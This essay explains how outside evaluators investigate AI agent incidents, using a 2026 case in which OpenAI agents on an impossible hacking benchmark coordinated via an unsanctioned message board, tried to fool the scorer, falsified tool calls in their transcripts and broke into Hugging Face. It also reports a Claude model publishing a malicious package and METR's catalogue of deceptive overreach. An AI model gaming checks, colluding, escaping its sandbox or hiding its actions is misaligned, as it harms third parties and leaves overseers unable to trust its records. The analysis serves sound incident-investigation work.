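# Investigating AI model failures from outside: how independent evaluators can reach reliable findings quickly

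## What an outside investigation of an AI incident is and what it asks

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit set by its developer or user. In an outside investigation, an organisation other than the developer tries to establish what the system did and why. Third-party evaluators, which more often test developers' models, do this work. One of them, METR, is a nonprofit that measures whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. All three organisations that reported serious incidents in the summer of 2026 asked METR for a review.

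Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, define an incident more narrowly, as an event in which the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm. That definition would leave out cases worth investigating. AISI's *Incident Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an AI system that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. Ezell and colleagues also argue, surely rightly, that existing reporting processes do not supply enough information to explain incidents involving AI agents, and that investigators need structured records such as the instructions a user gave.

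### The basic terms in an invented example

Suppose a developer wants to know how well a new model repairs software. The developer gives the model a slow billing program and tells it to make the program finish in under two seconds and to leave the timing script alone. The model works as an agent, which means it runs in a loop. It writes a command, a surrounding program runs the command and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, perhaps for hundreds of rounds. This all happens in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agent away from outside systems. At the end, another program, called a scorer, runs the timing script and records a pass if the time is below two seconds.

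After an hour without progress, the agent edits the timing script so that it always prints 1.4, and the scorer records a pass. Nobody would learn this from the score. The evidence is in the transcript of the run, which contains the instructions, each command and its result, and the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before it acts. If the model wrote there that the script was off limits but that the scorer would never check it, it knowingly broke a rule, which is misalignment. If it thought the script was part of the billing program, it made a mistake. The edit is identical in both cases, which is most of why AI incidents are difficult to investigate.

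The real cases had the same parts on a much larger scale. While working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this largely to look for ways to fool the scorer.

### The summer of 2026

OpenAI began the ExploitGym runs on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face was over by 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own. Two days later Anthropic started searching its own test records. On 30 July it reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The AI Security Institute noticed strange traffic leaving one of its tests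 on 28 July, and on 4 August it reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI had agreed on 29 July to let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examine its agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account.

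### What other inquiries leave open

Evaluators already test many models before release. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, less than two weeks before agents running on that model joined the activity that led to the Hugging Face attack. In such a test, evaluators choose the tasks to find out what the model could do, whereas investigators start with an event that no evaluator designed and have to work with whatever records exist. Testing tied to release dates also gives evaluators no occasion to examine models that aren't intended for production. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to such a model, which OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model" (HPIM). METR had already argued in its *Progress Report* (2026) that, for risks from misalignment, periodic assessments of a whole company look much more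 promising than assessments of single models at release.

A post-mortem is the developer's own account of an incident. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident discusses which production safeguards would have detected the attack, then sets out plans for securing the research network, monitoring chains of thought, changing how OpenAI trains its models and centralising its incident response. Only the developer can write much of this, since outsiders cannot redesign a network they do not run. But the developer also has the most to lose from an unflattering finding about its model. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and it was not their job to confirm its claims or judge its remedies. The two accounts overlap on the agents' conduct, so readers can compare them on that subject.

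Security firms write a third kind of document, the breach report, which traces an intruder's path through machines and accounts. OpenAI brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done on its network and Hugging Face's, and of the effects on third parties. It described METR and Redwood's task separately, as an assessment of model behaviour. Hugging Face also published a breach report, which is 23 pages long according to Fortune (2026). In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

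A count like that helps a victim decide which machines to rebuild, but it doesn't show what the agents were after. On 21 July OpenAI described its models as breaking in to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues later worked through the agents' messages and chains of thought, and concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the scorer worked, because many of them were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. A developer can hide answer keys better if agents are hunting for them, but if agents are trying to deceive the scorer because the task is impossible, they will still have the same incentive to do so.

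### The 44 earlier incidents

The behaviour had appeared before July. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR collected cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 of them. Eighteen come from METR's tests of models that companies had shared with it. Another 24 come from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies gave METR the remaining two anonymously.

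METR scores every incident on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception, which the *Progress Report* calls "deceptiveness", measures what the agent did to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to a user or choosing a method because it was less likely to attract notice. Each scale has four tiers, based on the oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier the agent stays within the bounds of its task, higher up it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. A Claude model then places each incident within its tier by judging how hard it would have been for a human to do the same, for overreach, or how hard the behaviour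 would have been to discover reliably, for deception.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 combine overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. By July that conclusion needed re-examining, because agents in the Hugging Face attack were researching ways to falsify their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained some falsified tool calls, though the ones they noticed were small tests.

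The catalogue shows that a kind of behaviour exists, but not how often it occurs. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, and picked the most interesting cases after a quick review. Anthropic's large share of the public cases may reflect how much Anthropic publishes as much as how its models behave. METR also warns that it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. Because the overreach scale uses the word "knowingly", a grader must decide what the agent knew before placing an incident on it, and for many of the public cases there is little published material on which to base that decision.

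### What METR wanted to know, and what it would need

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, on 28 July, METR published a post titled *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity here is a tendency to act in a certain way, as opposed to the ability to do so. METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and put the most serious through a deeper investigation, which independent researchers would lead or at least review in depth. METR is of course a likely candidate for that work, and one can discount the proposal a little for it. The questions stand up well on their own. Going by The Decoder's account and by the way Wijk and colleagues later restated them, METR wanted an investigation to establish:

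- which models took part, under what instructions and conditions, and with which safeguards active;
- what the agents did, and how their reasoning changed over the course of the incident;
- whether they took active steps to deceive people;
- whether separate instances of a model colluded;
- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances;
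- whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether it emerged suddenly or unexpectedly;
- whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably deal with the cause.

METR asked for several kinds of access to go with these questions, and none of them can stand in for the rest.

An investigation starts with complete transcripts, because a model's reasoning can change during a run and an extract can mislead in either direction. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 was trying to win a hacking exercise and considered publishing a malicious software package. Early on it noted that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". Later it convinced itself that the internet it had reached was a simulation and published the package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. A reader who saw only the early passage would conclude that the model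 knowingly attacked strangers, while one who saw only the later passage would call it an honest error. Neither conclusion fully fits the complete run, and an investigator needs all of it to determine when the belief changed and on what grounds. For cases where transcripts are not enough, METR asked for the environments in which the agents ran, so that investigators could reconstruct the events.

Staff interviews can supply facts that transcripts don't contain, such as how OpenAI selected the transcripts it handed over or what the model had practised during training. Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. One said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many of them treated requests from other agents as instructions. Several said that the models had been setting up improvised message boards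 since at least May. These remarks are not conclusive, but they give investigators leads to check.

To learn whether an agent would have gone further, investigators must be able to run the model. A transcript records only what happened in the circumstances that arose, not what the model would have done with a more sensitive target within reach or after a plain warning that the target was real. To find that out, investigators have to put the model back into a similar situation, change one feature, and repeat the test many times, since a model may act differently on each attempt. METR therefore asked for the ability to run every model involved. OpenAI had by then deactivated and encrypted HPIM, and the August investigators could not query it.

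To answer the questions about origins, investigators look at the training data. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely in future. If agents sometimes passed by cheating, training may have taught them to cheat. METR wanted to search the training records for such cheating with prompt-based classifiers. A prompt-based classifier is a model that reads each record and marks those containing a behaviour described in its prompt. This would give an estimate of how often similar incidents happened in training and help show whether the incident was isolated or part of a pattern.

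A classifier can only show that the behaviour occurred. Suppose it finds unauthorised message boards in 2% of training runs, and most of those runs earned good scores. Training could then have encouraged the behaviour, but the model might have behaved the same way without those runs. To test this with an ablation, the developer retrains the model without the suspect data, and the investigators check whether the behaviour becomes rarer. METR listed ablations as helpful for still more thorough investigations but not as a minimum, presumably because each one means paying for training again. Judging a planned countermeasure takes a similar experiment, using the repaired model instead of the retrained one.

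No developer granted all of this in the summer of 2026. The August investigation of OpenAI's agents covered the questions about models, instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, but not the broader pattern, the willingness to do worse, or how the behaviour arose in training. Anthropic spoke of giving METR all the transcripts and the ability to sample from the relevant models.

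### Who needs an answer quickly

METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower first investigations could give the public and other parties basic facts sooner. Investigators aim to report soon and to be right, but these aims conflict. How much they conflict depends on who is waiting for the findings and what they need to know.

The organisations an agent has broken into need answers first. They need to know what the agent reached and which credentials it took, but can do without most of the list above. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and wrote to the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to contact had not noticed anything. Waiting to establish why the model acted as it did would have left them exposed for no benefit.

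The developer has to decide at once what to switch off. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it began reading transcripts, and the AI Security Institute stopped its runs within an hour of the first alert. Decisions about retraining can wait longer and need much better evidence, because fixing the wrong cause may leave the behaviour in place.

Other laboratories may be running similar tests with the same weakness, and the evidence here supports early disclosure. OpenAI called its statement of 21 July preliminary, and its description of the agents' aim differs from what the outside investigators later concluded. Even so, Anthropic learned from the statement what to look for, and within three days it had found three incidents of its own in a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. The earliest dated back to April. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives elsewhere in the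 industry were pressing OpenAI for more detail that week.

Regulators and legislators get involved later, but they set deadlines. Senator Richard Blumenthal gave OpenAI until 24 September to reply to his letter, and Senator Josh Hawley wanted answers to 16 questions by 1 October, as midian182 reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Policymakers have few ways to get this information themselves. Two experts pointed out in Common Dreams that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts, and that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done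 so with OpenAI's consent.

An evaluator can ease the conflict by publishing what it knows and saying what it does not yet know. The AI Security Institute did this a week after its alarm went off. It reported the number of runs, the actions and the models, and said it could not yet be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. Questions about motive and extent take longer to answer, and the first answers may need revising. METR and Redwood's investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They went back twice, for new experiments and a much larger set of transcripts, and substantially expanded and revised their report before publishing it four weeks after agreeing its scope.

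## The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation, stage by stage

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a piece of software with a known vulnerability, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it got through. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from 7 July and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability.

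### From a request for help to an attack

Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on one of the impossible tasks posted a request for ideas in an internal software package store that agents in other sandboxes could also access. Other agents found it and replied, and the store became an unsanctioned message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues.

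Within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct one. They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts, but the agents spent days trying to get past the check they expected. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, tamper with their transcripts and interfere with the scoring. One agent, called PHASEONE[big] in the investigators' report because OpenAI redacted part of its name, sent out hundreds of assignments.

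This work led agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July one of them found exposed Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and early the next morning it found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose data. About 700 agents eventually took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Agents often recognised that they were no longer working on their assigned task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

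Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. By then, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents had run their own code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's production dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. People learned the number of attackers in late August. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) contrasted it with the one or two agents they had previously assumed.

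### What the investigators agreed to answer

The agreement of 29 July set seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack, had OpenAI deployed them internally or only tested them, and were any of them not intended for production?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
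5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate instances of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misaligned behaviour?

The first six closely follow questions that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh. A developer has an obvious interest in that question, since a faulty benchmark is a less embarrassing cause than a faulty model. The question was still fair, and the answer was largely yes. Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat, and launching so many at once, some with budgets for several days of work, meant that each agent had others running alongside it.

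The agreement excluded the wider pattern, worse behaviour in other circumstances, and the origins in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, and whether the agents had used the same board to attack anyone else.

OpenAI also set the dates of the period under investigation. The period began on 26 June, when, by OpenAI's account, a model first gained administrator access to the package store, and ended on 13 July, with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators could not check whether the June break-in was the first. Virtually all their transcripts dated from 7 July or later. They asked for and received only one earlier transcript, from the agent believed to have gained the administrator access. OpenAI had rebuilt the package store on 6 July, which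 erased the messages agents had previously left there.

These limits make sense for the two-day visit originally planned. They also mean that the investigators could describe the July attack in detail but say little about whether OpenAI should have anticipated it.

### First visit, 29 to 31 July

The investigators started on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a reconstructed set of about 150,000 entries from the message board. They soon asked for more. OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and then the full set of 1.2 million board entries, but the full set arrived late on the last day. (Agents often split a file across hundreds or thousands of entries, which is why 1.2 million entries come down to some 70,000 messages and files.)

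They interviewed about eight researchers and built tools for navigating the transcripts. They had an AI system check 10 to 30 transcripts at a time for particular behaviours, such as attempts to deceive people. They left with part of a draft, finished it on 1 August and sent it to OpenAI that evening. In it they said they could not draw confident conclusions because they were unsure how OpenAI had put the datasets together and how much was missing.

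OpenAI commented the next day and invited the investigators back. On the night of 3 August, they sent a detailed but optional request for broader data. To save time, they were willing to proceed with what they had, provided they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose that option, saying that reconstructing and sharing everything they requested would take substantial additional time.

### Second visit, 5 to 6 August

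This time the investigators had the full board and about 285 transcripts from the start. They also learned that OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. That is a sensible way to find an attack, but it reveals little about what else the agents were doing or how many took no part.

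With two more days, they decoded many of the files that agents had shared, estimated when individual actions took place, and began tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They searched all 285 transcripts, instead of a small sample, for specific behaviours. They now better understood how agents reasoned about ethical limits, and had mapped the conventions the agents had invented for working together, such as personal mailboxes and the right to veto a plan. They were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was.

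More seriously, the tracing showed that most of the messages about Hugging Face that the investigators sampled came from agents whose transcripts they did not have. They reported this in the draft they submitted on 7 August as a reason they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, confirmed the finding, and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity. On 12 August, it sent its comments and redactions and invited the investigators to examine a more complete set of transcripts.

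### Third visit, 15 to 16 August

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing their total to about 1,300. The selection rule was much simpler than before. It included every ExploitGym run by HPIM or GPT-5.6 Sol between 7 and 13 July whose transcript contained the message board's address. The investigators could now trace almost any message to its author, and they revised several of their earlier beliefs.

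"PHASEONE", a word that appeared repeatedly on the board, was part of an agent's name and usually meant PHASEONE[big], the agent handing out assignments. The investigators had thought it was a stage in a collective project. They also found that a name on the board usually referred to the same agent from one message to the next, which they had been unsure about. This let them follow individual agents through the incident and put the large projects in order.

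On the third visit, the investigators also discovered that agents had falsified tool calls in some of the transcripts they had been reading. In these cases the transcript showed a false result for a command, and with the later techniques the agent could run a different command from the one recorded. The first search for deception had missed this, but a new search for transcript tampering, with some follow-up work, found at least 96 transcripts with clear evidence of it.

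The investigators could not use all of the new material in two days. They ran searches for large joint projects and team structures but did not have time to read and use much of the analysis. They discovered late that an agent with a very large remaining budget had ended its run for an experiment on the scorer, after other agents persuaded it to. They never found out how the experiment went. Some findings still rest on the earlier data. The conclusion that agents understood they were doing something unintended draws on searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts, taken from the set that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion.

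### Where the 28 days went

Wijk and colleagues give enough dates in their appendix to account for nearly all of the 28 days between the agreement and publication.

| Dates | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | First visit (from the evening of 29 July) | 2 |
| 1–3 August | Investigators write a draft, revise it after OpenAI's comments and request broader data | 3 |
| 4 August | OpenAI has the data request | 1 |
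| 5–6 August | Second visit | 2 |
| 7 August | Investigators expand the draft | 1 |
| 8–12 August | OpenAI reviews and redacts the draft, repeats the sampling test and collects more transcripts | 5 |
| 13–14 August | Investigators revise the draft and specify the data they need; OpenAI agrees to most of it | 2 |
| 15–16 August | Third visit | 2 |
| 17–19 August | Investigators rewrite the report | 3 |
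| 20–24 August | OpenAI comments and redacts twice, with a day of revision in between | 5 |
| 25–26 August | Final preparation and publication | 2 |

The investigators spent six of the 28 days on OpenAI's premises. Of the other 22, OpenAI was responsible for the next step on about 11 and the investigators on about nine. The remaining two came at the end, before both organisations published. The split is approximate because the appendix usually gives a date or an evening rather than an hour, and both sides sometimes worked at the same time.

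The six days matter because the investigators analyzed the records on site and could not go back to check them while writing elsewhere. They quote an agent's reasoning and admit that they lost track of which agent it was. They also describe an agent agreeing to sacrifice its own task, but cannot confirm that it followed through.

The wait for transcripts was the longest delay that improved the findings. The investigators asked for broader data on the night of 3 August and received something close to it on 15 August. A plain text search produced the final set, so asking for one on the first day might have saved a week or more, though the published timeline does not show how long OpenAI needed to collect the files. Comments, redactions and revisions took up the last week, from 19 August, which produced no new evidence.

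The public waited 44 days after the attack ended, and the first 16 passed before the investigation began. OpenAI took six days to notice that something was wrong, two more to connect it to Hugging Face and disclose it, and another eight to reach an agreement with the investigators. An evaluator with standing access could have saved some of the last eight days, but not the first six.

### What an early report would have missed

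The investigators could have published a report around 4 August, straight after the first visit, because OpenAI returned comments on that draft within a day. The report could probably have named the two models, described the agents' instructions and explained that many of the tasks were impossible. Those facts changed little later and would have been useful to other laboratories running similar tests.

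Readers would have had no reliable idea of the attack's scale, though. Nobody could have counted 700 attackers among 1,200 agents from 285 transcripts, let alone from the 80 that the investigators had at first. OpenAI had chosen those transcripts for signs of intrusion, so the share of agents that joined the attack would have looked too high. About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, some because their runs had ended before it began.

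The early report would also have lacked the history needed to understand the attack. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most activity on the board was aimed at making cheating look legitimate. A reader who knew only about the intrusion would reasonably have concluded that the agents had set out to break into Hugging Face, when most of them had been working on something else and turned to it late.

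The most damaging omission would have been the falsified tool calls. The investigators would have based their public account of what the agents did on transcripts, without warning that some of the agents had altered them. The alterations they found were small and obvious tests, so the main account would not have changed. But that was luck, and nobody could have known it on 4 August.

An early report could still have been worthwhile. A few pages on the models, the instructions and the benchmark would have remained accurate, provided they said plainly that the scale and the agents' methods were still unknown. The investigators offered to go ahead with incomplete data, which suggests that they saw some value in such a report.

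### OpenAI's report of the same day

OpenAI's post-mortem begins well before the attack. Agents left their first message in the package store on 12 May, during training, and by 26 May they were using the store to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board, and also saw cases of disallowed internet access. On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After the store failed on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company repaired the store and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board or grasp its significance.

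The outside investigators' remit covered almost none of this, and it is the most important material missing from their report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with it. The 27 June alert is especially hard to explain away, because the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing and let them continue.

According to OpenAI, agents turned back to the company's own systems after 13 July. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research computing cluster, and an alert that day finally set off a full response. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using HPIM's model family, and two days later it stopped training HPIM and models derived from it.

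OpenAI had evidence about the behaviour's origins that no outsider could see. It searched the records of past training runs and found that agents had probed systems outside their task increasingly often over part of a run that contributed to HPIM. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a high reward. This is good evidence that training rewarded such conduct at least some of the time. It does not show how much of the July behaviour came from those rewards, since OpenAI reports no experiment in which it trained the model without them. OpenAI's summary post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is suitably cautious, stating that the reinforcement "may have contributed".

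OpenAI's figures also strengthen the answer to the seventh question. Its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the board.

OpenAI's claims about safeguards need more care. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and that ChatGPT's production instructions and surrounding software can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both results come from tests OpenAI ran itself after the incident. OpenAI also says it used hindsight from this incident to improve its monitor for the retrospective reviews. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different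 one.

The outside report is much stronger on the agents themselves. It counts them, follows the main coordinator and sets out how one project led to another, and OpenAI's technical report does none of this. Wijk and colleagues also looked for agents that tried to warn a human, and found between three and six that considered it but none that did it. They explain at length what was wrong with their own data, which OpenAI's report does not do.

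The two accounts partly disagree about motive. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack. It classified about 60 as mainly wanting to understand or reach the scorer and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check the classifications closely, and they warn that the two motives are often hard to separate. OpenAI's summary post is closer to the investigators' view, describing agents that already had the correct flag and kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer.

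A disagreement about the records is harder to settle. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to falsify tool calls "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but the investigators found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Perhaps OpenAI means that no agent edited a log afterwards. Both statements could then be true, because a log can accurately record a result that an agent has faked. However, the faked result would still mislead a monitor reading that log.

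Agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation, because both rest on OpenAI's records and OpenAI says that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. OpenAI also commented several times on drafts of the investigators' report, but did not share drafts of its own. The reports still differ on at least one point. Wijk and colleagues write that the agent searching for Hugging Face credentials on 10 July found two that worked, while OpenAI says it found 14.

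## Records and models that must be kept before anything goes wrong

OpenAI and the outside investigators could describe the July attack only as far as OpenAI's systems had recorded it. An investigator can ask a developer for more transcripts, but only if its systems saved them. Engineers decide what to record months before an incident, usually with storage costs or debugging in mind.

Ezell and colleagues propose making those decisions by listing the possible causes of an incident and working back to the records that would reveal each one.

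### From causes to records

The approach comes from aviation, where investigators trace a crash from the unsafe act back to the conditions around it, the supervision and the organisation. For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups.

System factors are what the developer built in, and they stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (ordinary code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors are specific to one use, and include how the user worded the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it came across. In a cognitive error, the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, chooses badly, or carries out a good choice wrongly. System and contextual factors give rise to these errors,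 which are the last step before the harm. Ezell and colleagues use words like "understanding" as labels for observable faults, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

The records also fall into groups: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. Most records help identify only one kind of cause. For example, investigators may find a system factor in a change log or a contextual factor in a web page that the agent read. Within the activity logs, only the chain of thought, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps and identifiers help identify all three kinds of cause.

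### An invented deletion

Suppose a housing association uses an agent to tidy its files. An employee asks it to delete the tenant records "we no longer need". The agent lists the files, sees that each is marked A or C, and deletes the 3,000 marked A, which stands for "active". It reports success, but the association has lost the records of everyone now living in its flats.

An investigator can start with the chain of thought, where the agent wrote that A probably meant "archived", so it seems to have made an error of understanding. This is good evidence but not proof, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what drove its action. The agent had to guess because the scaffolding cut the file list off after 500 lines, and the key to the letters was on the last line. An investigator needs both the model's log and the log of the filing software's output to see this, since the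 model's log alone makes it look as though the software never supplied a key. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to store the inputs and outputs of every component, not only the model's.

The change log shows that an update the week before introduced the 500-line limit, so other customers may be losing files too. The permission settings show that an administrator had allowed the agent to delete files permanently. The administrator did that in an earlier session, so it would not appear in this session's log.

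The framework is less helpful if the agent knew what it was doing. Suppose it had written that A meant "active" and that deleting those files would finish the job sooner. That would still count as a cognitive error, because Ezell and colleagues' category covers both agents that pursue an undesirable goal and agents that do a job badly. Investigators who want to separate misalignment from mistakes have to make that distinction themselves. They need the same records either way, so this limitation has little effect on what to keep.

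### What a rerun needs

The agent might have deleted the files even if the key had been present. To find out, investigators would put the missing line back and rerun the agent from the same point many times. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* covers experiments of this kind and sets the full message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum requirement.

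A language model works from the text it is given, so investigators can return it to any moment in a run by supplying the message history, which is everything it had read and written up to then. If the scaffolding had shortened a long history to fit the context window, they need the shortened version that the model saw.

The file system matters because the restarted agent will issue new commands, which must return what they would have returned in the original run. In the housing case, the snapshot would have to be taken before the deletion.

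Investigators also need the same model and surrounding system that were in use when the failure happened. Ezell and colleagues ask for the exact version of both, and for settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. In serious cases, investigators may also need the scaffolding code and access to the model's internals.

Live outside services are the hardest part to reproduce. Websites change, and if the original action was an attack, nobody should repeat it on the real target. Investigators can use recorded replies as long as the agent makes the same requests. When it makes a new one, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests having a language model simulate the reply. The simulated reply may be one the real service would never give. An agent that notices something odd may also conclude that it is in a test and behave differently.

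Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could more plausibly have restarted a single agent at one decision than rerun the whole attack. They could have chosen, for example, the moment an agent learned of the attack and joined in, and kept the other agents' messages fixed as part of its history. For that they would have needed the agent's transcript and the model. A full rerun was never realistic because it would have needed some 1,200 agents reading one another's messages, and Hugging Face's servers as they were before the repairs.

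### The model that nobody could question

Wijk and colleagues had the transcript but no access to the model, HPIM. On 28 July, the day METR asked for investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, OpenAI announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" HPIM from research access. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers could not use the model either.

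HPIM still exists. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff moved the saved versions of the model family into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. They had locked down the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by 23 July, six days before OpenAI agreed to the outside investigation, so the lockdown looks like part of the emergency response rather than an attempt to obstruct the investigators.

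OpenAI had good reason to stop everything first and work out the details later. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access.

It is harder to see why the lockdown had to rule out supervised questioning in mid-August. OpenAI staff could have run HPIM on a machine with no network connection and only simulated tools. The investigators could then have given it a transcript cut off just before a decision and read what it wrote next. For example, they could have told the agent that the scorer did not read transcripts and checked whether it still joined the attack. The result would have been better evidence of motive than further reading. The setup would have taken staff time in a very busy month, and decrypting the model carries some risk, but OpenAI has not published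 an argument that the risk was too high.

GPT-5.6 Sol was available, and the investigators used it to analyse transcripts. It was a poor substitute for HPIM as a test subject, because few of the agents ran on it and OpenAI had trained HPIM specifically to be persistent. OpenAI does not name the model it used in its own test of its production instructions and software. If that model was not HPIM, the result is weaker evidence about what would have happened in July.

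Locking the model away also loses the developer some trust. One reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* guessed that OpenAI was covering up what it could, especially about HPIM, to protect its research secrets. The commenter offered no evidence of a cover-up, and the date of the lockdown counts against the idea. But OpenAI can't easily dispel such suspicions while nobody outside the company can examine the model.

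### Copying before repairing

Repairs can destroy evidence as thoroughly as an attacker can. The July rebuild of the package store cleared the message board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's summary, but the responders had preserved the old storage first. That may be why OpenAI's technical report could quote the first note on the board.

On 20 July, keeping a copy of evidence proved useful within a day. Agents had been using a customer's account at an outside storage service to hold stolen data and attack tools. OpenAI arranged to preserve the public files there before removing them, and its responders found Hugging Face credentials in the preserved copies. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own break-in. The overlap was strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same attack. If OpenAI had deleted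 the files without preserving them, the connection might have taken longer to find.

### Actions without times

The transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within the time and computing power available. This would be a minor problem with a single agent, whose transcript shows the order of its actions, but it is a serious gap with 1,200 agents, because an investigator has to know which agent acted first to tell whether one copied another.

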